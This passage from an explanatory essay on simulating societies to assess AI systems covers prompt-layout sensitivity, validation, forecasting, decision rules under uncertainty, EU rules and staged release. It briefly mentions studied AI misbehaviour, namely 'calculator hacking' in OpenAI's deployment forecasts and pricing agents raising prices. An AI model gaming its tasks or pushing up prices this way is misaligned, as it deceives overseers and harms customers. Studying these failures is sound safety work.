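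Three things weaken this case. First, models may remember published experiments, so replicating those experiments may overstate the models' accuracy. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that the model had probably read about, but none in a new one. Second, GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, which are effects that depend on some other condition. Questions about an AI's goal often concern such effects, for example whether a ranking rule affects heavy users differently from light ones. Third, simulated effects can correlate highly with human ones even if they are all too large. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they tend to be larger than human effects. This is partly because simulated answers vary less, which makes effects look larger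 when researchers express them in standard deviations. A shift of 5 points is 0.25 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 0.5 if it is 10.

Simulated users can also mislead developers who are testing a system before release. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a test of inferring writing preferences that was run with people and then with GPT-4o simulating the participants. GPT-4o lacked people's biases but had others, and the two versions led to different findings.

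Newer models may simulate people more accurately, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the older GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. The twins were inaccurate partly because they knew more and reasoned better than the people they simulated, and a more capable model could make that worse. For now, the evidence supports using simulated people to guess the direction of a simple effect, with a human sample to check it, but not to estimate the size of an effect or to predict minorities' responses or rare reactions.

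### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a small change can alter how a simulated society behaves. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a persona describing a strategic person who wants to maximise their payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

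With GPT-5.2, players given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had used only the paragraph would have concluded that strategic agents cooperate, when using only the list would have led to the opposite conclusion.

If the software couldn't read a player's reply after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a layout that led to garbled replies would have made players look selfish. The logs mark these replies, so anyone can check whether this happened.

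In October the same team published a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. When the model instead played against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, the layout changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between two copies thus nearly tripled the effect, plausibly because one defection provokes another. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, though by less, and reduced it for DeepSeek. Testing one agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict how sensitive a group of them will be to such changes.

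Layout also affected a simulated social network in which 100 agents discussed whether to regulate advanced AI. When the personas were changed from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, but it chose the same agent to answer only 55% of the time. With prose, agents answered those with opposing views more often, and a measure of how strongly like-minded agents stick together fell by 0.194. The simulation was meant to study social structure, yet rebuilding the network so that more neighbours shared a view had moved the same measure by only 0.145 in the May study.

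The two papers also differ on which settings matter. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active made no significant difference. In October, how often agents were active mattered and the number of posts did not. The papers used different statistical tests, which may explain some of this, but the disagreement raises doubts about a method meant to find out what a simulation depends on.

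Sensitivity to wording is sometimes a real finding. When Fish and colleagues changed two lines in a pricing agent's instructions, prices rose. That result applies to real products, because firms will deploy agents with instructions like those. But when a model simulates customers or voters, any change caused by the prompt's layout must be an artefact, because real people have no prompt.

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit for this. Their checklist, TRAILS, has eight kinds of design choice, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network, and five kinds of presentation, such as format, wording and the order of instructions. An accompanying "audit card" has five steps:

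1. State the claim.
2. List the choices that might affect it, and separate those that are part of the social question from those that should not matter.
3. Fix in advance which choices to vary and what would count as the claim surviving.
4. Report how much the results moved.
5. Say where the claim holds.

The proposed audit of a simulation has four possible verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The audit is light when the simulation only suggests an idea, stricter when it is supposed to explain a mechanism, and strictest when it will inform public policy.

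They answer the objection that every method is sensitive to something by saying that other fields have developed routines for handling this, while this one hasn't. Cost is a harder objection. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a modest simulation with 100 agents, which needs 100,000 model calls. At mid-2025 prices, a run cost $5 with the cheapest GPT-4.1 model and $100 with the full one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 to $100,000. (The review gives half a million for the upper figure, but its own prices imply $100,000.) Testing three persona layouts costs much less, and the evidence above suggests it should come first.

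Audits are also limited because nobody knows all the choices that might matter. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a few decisions about how to generate simulated survey answers changed how well those answers matched human data, and no combination was best throughout. Some of the best-performing combinations used little or no demographic information, although the aim was to simulate people from their demographics. A robust result can also be wrong. If every model is too polite, for example, changing the layout won't reveal it.

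### How researchers validate their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. They looked for operational validity, which means that a model is accurate enough for its purpose, by asking whether each validation check tested what the model was meant to explain, whether it used human data, and whether the result held over several runs.

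Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgement, and 22 relied mainly on it. Typically, researchers or paid raters judged whether the agents' behaviour looked believable, though in some cases a language model did. About half of the studies compared their simulations with human data or another objective benchmark, but the data were often irrelevant to the study's question. For example, a study of how a ranking algorithm affects users might show that its agents write like people on Twitter, which is irrelevant unless the algorithm ranks posts by style. Data on when people share a post, or whom they follow afterwards, would be relevant. Most of the studies also reported only one run.

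One person classified all the studies, so the counts may be somewhat off. The search ended in March 2025, and the field has moved since. The published review is milder than the draft. In the draft, Larooij and Törnberg wrote that none of the studies had done the necessary sensitivity analysis, and asked whether language models add anything to such simulations beyond novelty. In the final version, they accept that the models may be useful for early theorising and for trying out ideas quickly.

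Their main criticism remains after the softening. Simple models like Schelling's are useful because anyone can see why they work, and heavily calibrated models are useful because they match data. Simulations with language models are so far too opaque and too loosely tied to data to be useful in either way.

### Earning trust through forecasts

Agent-based models can meet the stricter standard of forecasting periods they were not fitted to. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated the Austrian economy with millions of households and firms. It set up the model from national accounts, census data and tables of what each industry buys from the others, then used it to forecast economic growth, inflation and other quantities for such periods.

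The researchers compared the agent-based model's forecasts with those of two standard models. One is a statistical model that predicts each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. The other is the type of model that central banks use, with households and firms that plan ahead. The agent-based model's forecasts were competitive with those of both. The researchers also used it to estimate the economic effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdown.

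Testing a model on quarters its builders haven't seen addresses the worry about adjustable parameters, because they can't adjust the model to fit those quarters. Comparing its forecasts with simple ones is just as important. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, failed to beat a forecast of "no change".

Good forecasts in ordinary times show that a model captures how an economy runs under its existing rules. But the habit and sorting models would forecast next year's repayments equally well and still disagree about what happens when the lender starts to help. A forecasting record can be used to rule out many bad models, but not to identify which model is right about a new AI goal. For that, the record would have to include past interventions. For example, a platform could simulate each of its last three ranking changes, using only data from before that change, and compare the results with what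 actually happened.

Language models complicate such tests because the outcome may be in their training data. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using simulated households and firms to estimate indices of consumer confidence and business activity for dates after the model's training data end. The design is sound, and developers could apply it to AI goals by simulating changes to those goals that companies made after the cutoff.

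### Rare events and long horizons

If an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its probability per run could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty runs without a disaster are therefore compatible with a disaster in one run out of ten. Emergence AI reports one run per town, which is too few to rule out even events that happen half the time.

Engineers can study rare failures with fewer runs by saving the runs that come closest to failure and restarting many copies from there. If 1 in 100 runs reaches a bank panic, and 1 in 100 copies restarted from a panic ends in collapse, the probability of collapse is about 1 in 10,000, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate it. But this is the probability inside the model. If the real danger comes from something the modeller left out, such as a rumour that spreads through group chats, the estimate will be irrelevant,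 however precise it is.

Errors can also compound over a long simulation. If a harm grows by 2% a month in reality but by 3% in the simulation, simulated growth is 43% after one year, compared with actual growth of 27%. After five years, the figures are 489% and 228%. Comparisons between goals are more reliable, because errors shared by both simulations tend to cancel.

AI systems also change faster than societies do. OpenAI's replay study covered four successive models in eight months. If a simulation projects how one model's dispositions would affect a town over ten years, the model's maker will probably have replaced it within the first year. Long simulations make more sense for goals that outlast a model, such as a platform's decision to rank by clicks.

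### Measures that contain a value judgement

Even a perfect simulation would not settle which outcome is better. Consider two invented towns of four households. In the first, one household has an income of 10 and the other three have 30 each. In the second, three households have 20 each and one has 40. Both towns have a total income of 100 and a Gini coefficient of 0.15. The AI Economist's first objective, equality × productivity, gives both a score of 80, so a planner with that goal would rank them equally.

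Most people would prefer one town to the other. Someone who cares most about the poorest household will prefer the second, where nobody has less than 20, while someone who wants as many households as possible to be comfortable may prefer the first. The formula rates the two towns equally, and no data on real households could show whether that is correct.

The other cases involve similar choices. A count of crimes in Emergence World gives a punch the same weight as an arson. In the lending studies, a group can end up with lower credit scores but better access to loans. Luo and colleagues argue that the people a simulation represents should help decide which outcomes it measures, because otherwise a political choice enters the debate looking like a technical one. Modellers can make that choice easier to see by publishing the full distribution of outcomes alongside the score, so that readers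 who disagree with the formula can apply another.

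## What the simulations have been used for and when they can guide a decision

How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on how people will use the result. A simulation that is useless for forecasting can still reveal a danger nobody had considered.

### Four uses, from the least to the most demanding

The least demanding use of a simulation is to show that a harm is possible. Liu and colleagues showed that a lending rule that equalises approval rates can lower the credit scores of the group it is meant to help. Such a result needs plausible assumptions and correct reasoning, but not precise numbers. It gives a bank a reason to check its own rule, but doesn't show how likely the harm is.

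Simulations can also suggest failures to test for. For example, a retailer that has read Fish and colleagues' pricing study could test its own pricing agent with several versions of the instructions and against several kinds of rival. This use requires evidence that some simulated failures have also appeared in real systems, but the share can be small. If one in ten does and each test costs $1,000, finding a real failure costs about $10,000, which is cheap if the failure would cost millions.

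Ranking options before a trial requires more accuracy, because a low-ranked option may never be tried. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used simulation to narrow down public measures against AI harms. For this purpose, the order of the options matters more than the size of their effects. Suppose a platform has 20 ranking rules and can test only five on real users. Five rules picked at random include the best one 25% of the time. A simulator that puts the best rule in its top five 60% of the time more than doubles that chance, even if it gets every effect size wrong.

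To justify relying on such a ranking, developers would need to show that the simulator's earlier rankings agreed with trials and that the order holds up under an audit like the one Ye and colleagues propose. The trial evidence may be hard to get, since even Stray and colleagues' large trial could not show which ranker was best.

The most demanding use is forecasting how often something will happen, and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the main example. Such forecasts need a record of being more accurate than simple alternatives, and their errors must be small enough for the decision. For example, a company might release a model only if it misbehaves in a certain way in fewer than 30 of every 100,000 replies. A forecast of 20 leaves room for an error of a factor of 1.5, which was OpenAI's median. To leave room for an error of a factor of 21, like the one for calculator hacking, the forecast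 would have to be about 1.4.

### Choosing when simulators disagree

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the standard ways to choose an option without knowing which model of the world is true. The chooser first discards any option that does no better than some other option in every model and worse in at least one. Three rules can then decide among the rest:

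- Expected value: give each model a probability and choose the option with the highest average score.
- Maximin: choose the option with the best worst score.
- Minimax regret: choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

An option's regret in a model is the gap between its score and the best score that any option gets in that model:

regret = best score in the model − this option's score

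In an invented example, a company can rank posts on its platform by clicks, by survey answers or by a mixture of the two. It has three models of society. In the first, users' tastes stay the same. In the second, tastes shift towards what the feed shows. In the third, authors change their posts to suit the ranking. The company considers the first model 60% likely and the others 20% each. Scores measure users' welfare from 0 to 100.

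| Objective | Stable tastes | Shifting tastes | Adapting authors | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 90 | 50 | 10 | **66** | 10 | 35 |
| Mixture | 70 | 65 | 30 | 61 | 30 | **20** |
| Surveys | 50 | 50 | 45 | 49 | **45** | 40 |

The company would choose a different objective under each rule. It would choose clicks if it maximised expected value, but only because it considers the first model likely enough. If it considered that model less than 47% likely and split the remaining probability equally, the mixture would have the highest expected value. Under minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities, the company would choose the mixture because it is never more than 20 points below the best choice. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory doesn't determine which rule is right.

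They make the choice of which models to include matter more. If the company had never considered that authors might adapt, minimax regret would favour clicks, with a largest regret of 15. The company would also have discarded surveys at the start, since the mixture beats them in both remaining models. Adding a far-fetched model can be just as harmful. With a fourth model in which clicks score 80 and the other objectives 30, minimax regret would again choose clicks, however unlikely that model is.

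Adding an option that nobody would choose can even change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the company adds an objective that scores 0, 0 and 80 in the three original models. The addition raises the best score under adapting authors from 45 to 80. The mixture's largest regret rises to 50, so minimax regret now selects surveys, whose largest regret is 40.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate measures. The researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature, used them to derive candidate plans, and tested each plan across the structures. Allowing for disagreement between models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

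### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which uses simulations to find out when a plan fails, has roots in an argument about combat simulations at RAND, a US research institute. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged supporters of the simulations to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

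Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim of robust decision making as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts run a proposed plan through many plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. The revised plan often includes warning signs to watch for and actions to take if they appear. The platform in the example could launch the mixture, track the share of authors who post provocations, and switch to surveys if that share passes a limit.

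Analysts can't use the method to find a failure that none of the simulated futures include. They also have to define good performance, and the ranking of plans can depend on the definition they choose. A plan to switch later works only if switching still helps by then.

### A search through two billion combinations

People who expect the same outcomes can still disagree about how much those outcomes matter. Barnett and colleagues studied how such disagreements affect the choice of public measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by generative AI in the media. They varied the measures rather than an AI system's goal, but a similar approach could compare goals.

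Members of the public had proposed the measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The list for political manipulation has 31. Each can be in or out, so there are 2^31 combinations, or about 2.1 billion. Each combination gets the score

score = *α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights that the user chooses.

To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the measures applied. A model then rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after the rewrite. The four researchers rated the costs themselves. Public support combines how strongly members of the public agree with the measures and how much priority they give them. The researchers put all these quantities on a common scale before adding them up.

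Rating every combination of measures would cost too much, so Barnett and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. For political manipulation, it started with about 200 random combinations and scored them. It then mixed parts of pairs to create new combinations, favouring pairs with high scores, and occasionally added or dropped a measure at random. It repeated this until the best score stopped improving. The method may miss the best combination, and repeated runs often gave different results. A run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

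The table shows averages across the three harms. Severity is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Weight on harm reduction | Weight on cost | Weight on public support | Measures chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
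| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

The formula partly explains why the top-ranked lists are short. It sums costs across measures but averages public support, so adding a measure always raises the cost, while support rises only if the new measure is more popular than the average of the others.

When cost had no weight, the algorithm could also choose measures that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible, and it did so in 67% of those runs. When cost did have weight, the researchers excluded these measures, which left 22 measures and about 4.2 million combinations for political manipulation.

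Barnett and colleagues emphasise that their scores reflect perceived rather than actual harm reduction. In a test on 18 stories, the model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings. This suggests the model can predict how severe people will find a story, but it isn't evidence that the story would come true.

In the table, a list of one or two measures reduced severity almost three quarters as much as a list of eleven. The first measure may matter most, but a language model may also write a milder story whenever its instructions mention a new measure. Rewriting the stories under an irrelevant measure would show how large that effect is. The results are therefore best used to suggest which measures deserve a proper evaluation, as the researchers intend.

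### The case for simulating whole societies

Rating stories one at a time can't show how people's reactions build on one another. *AGI-Complete Evaluation* (Leibo, 2024) recommends using agent-based models to study this. One of its examples is an AI assistant that books tables at many restaurants and later cancels all but one. Suppose each assistant makes five bookings. If one diner in a hundred has an assistant, about 4% of bookings are cancelled. If everyone has one, 80% are, and restaurants will start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. An evaluator who tested one assistant would see that it gets its user a table but would not see these wider effects.

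Leibo calls this an "equilibrium selection risk". A custom may survive only because some action takes effort, and AI can remove that effort. People could always have made five bookings, but few bothered. The change can also be for the better, so Leibo suggests looking for opportunities as well as risks.

Leibo's main argument is that agent-based models will improve along with AI, because "the agents themselves will get better". This is more convincing for simulated AI systems than for simulated people. Researchers can put the real assistants into a simulation and vary their goals, how many users have an assistant, or how much the assistants reveal to one another. The restaurant owners are harder to simulate, and Peng and colleagues found that newer models don't always imitate people better. New AI agents also make society more complicated, so simulations may not catch up even as they improve.

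### Three preconditions, and the misuse of accurate simulators

Luo and colleagues see great potential in simulations of society but want three preconditions for their use in public policy.

Nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Historical data on such groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation that fits the data well can make that discrimination look like a fact about the group. Luo and colleagues would give such a simulation little weight unless its developers had calibrated it with the group's participation, checked it against the group's own accounts and disclosed what it leaves out.

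The second is participation. The people a simulation represents should help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes to measure. Before the results inform a recommendation, they should get a plain-language explanation and a formal chance to contest it.

The third is accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, so that the developer, the agency and the politician can't blame one another. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision need a way to challenge it.

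These demands are sensible, but Luo and colleagues go too far in counting any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can misjudge their own behaviour or disagree about it, so a difference is a reason to investigate both the model and the reports. Participation is also easier to arrange for a town than for a global platform, which would have to decide who speaks for its users.

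Meeting the preconditions would not prevent misuse, and a more accurate simulation is more dangerous when misused. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of the crowd at a large event can improve evacuation plans or help an attacker cause the most harm. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour can help a government design services or plan deportations. Simulating AI goals raises the same problem, because a simulator that can find the feed with the least hostility can also find the one with the most if someone reverses the sign of the objective.

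Luo and colleagues call on developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation, who should interpret it and how others have used it. Such reports would make it easier to criticise public uses of a simulation but would not stop someone from using it privately. Developers could restrict access to the simulator, but that would make independent validation harder.

### What European rules accept as evidence

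The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI accepts simulations as evidence but doesn't require them. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating the capabilities and effects of their most advanced models. The code lists simulations as one possible method, along with benchmarks and adversarial testing, but doesn't specify simulations of society. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

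Simulation could also play a part in two other commitments. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A stress test like those used in robust decision making could help produce this list. Signatories must also add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose forecasts have often been wrong should therefore leave a wider margin.

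OpenAI already includes replay forecasts in its safety evidence, but these concern the model's behaviour and not its effects on society.

The EU also provides for tests in real conditions, including regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. New provisions on real-world testing and access to sandboxes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. But The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that in May only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, and that a provisional agreement moved the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027.

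### Staged release as the next check

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few users first and expands access if monitoring finds no problems. The *Code of Practice* lists this among its examples of safety measures. The company can start with vetted users and initially withhold the model's parameters.

If the company chooses the first users at random, as in the news feed trials, it can also test its simulation's predictions. Before the first stage, it should record these predictions and which results would make it stop.

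A staged release can reliably reveal rare harms only by exposing many people to them. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of including a case, and a stage of that size harms three people on average. Developers therefore have to use simulations and targeted tests to look for rare harms before the first stage.

Testing a system on a small random group won't show changes that depend on how many people use it. If 1% of diners get the booking assistant, restaurants will see few extra cancellations and will probably keep their rules. The company could instead give the assistant to everyone in a few towns and compare them with similar towns that don't have it. This would show how local restaurants respond, but not what a national chain would do if the whole country had the assistant.

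The company also has to stop early enough for stopping to help. It can't recall a model's parameters once it has published them, and in the invented feed, switching after the second round is too late to help Ben and Cleo. The company can use a simulation to estimate roughly how long it has, and plan its first review well before that time runs out.
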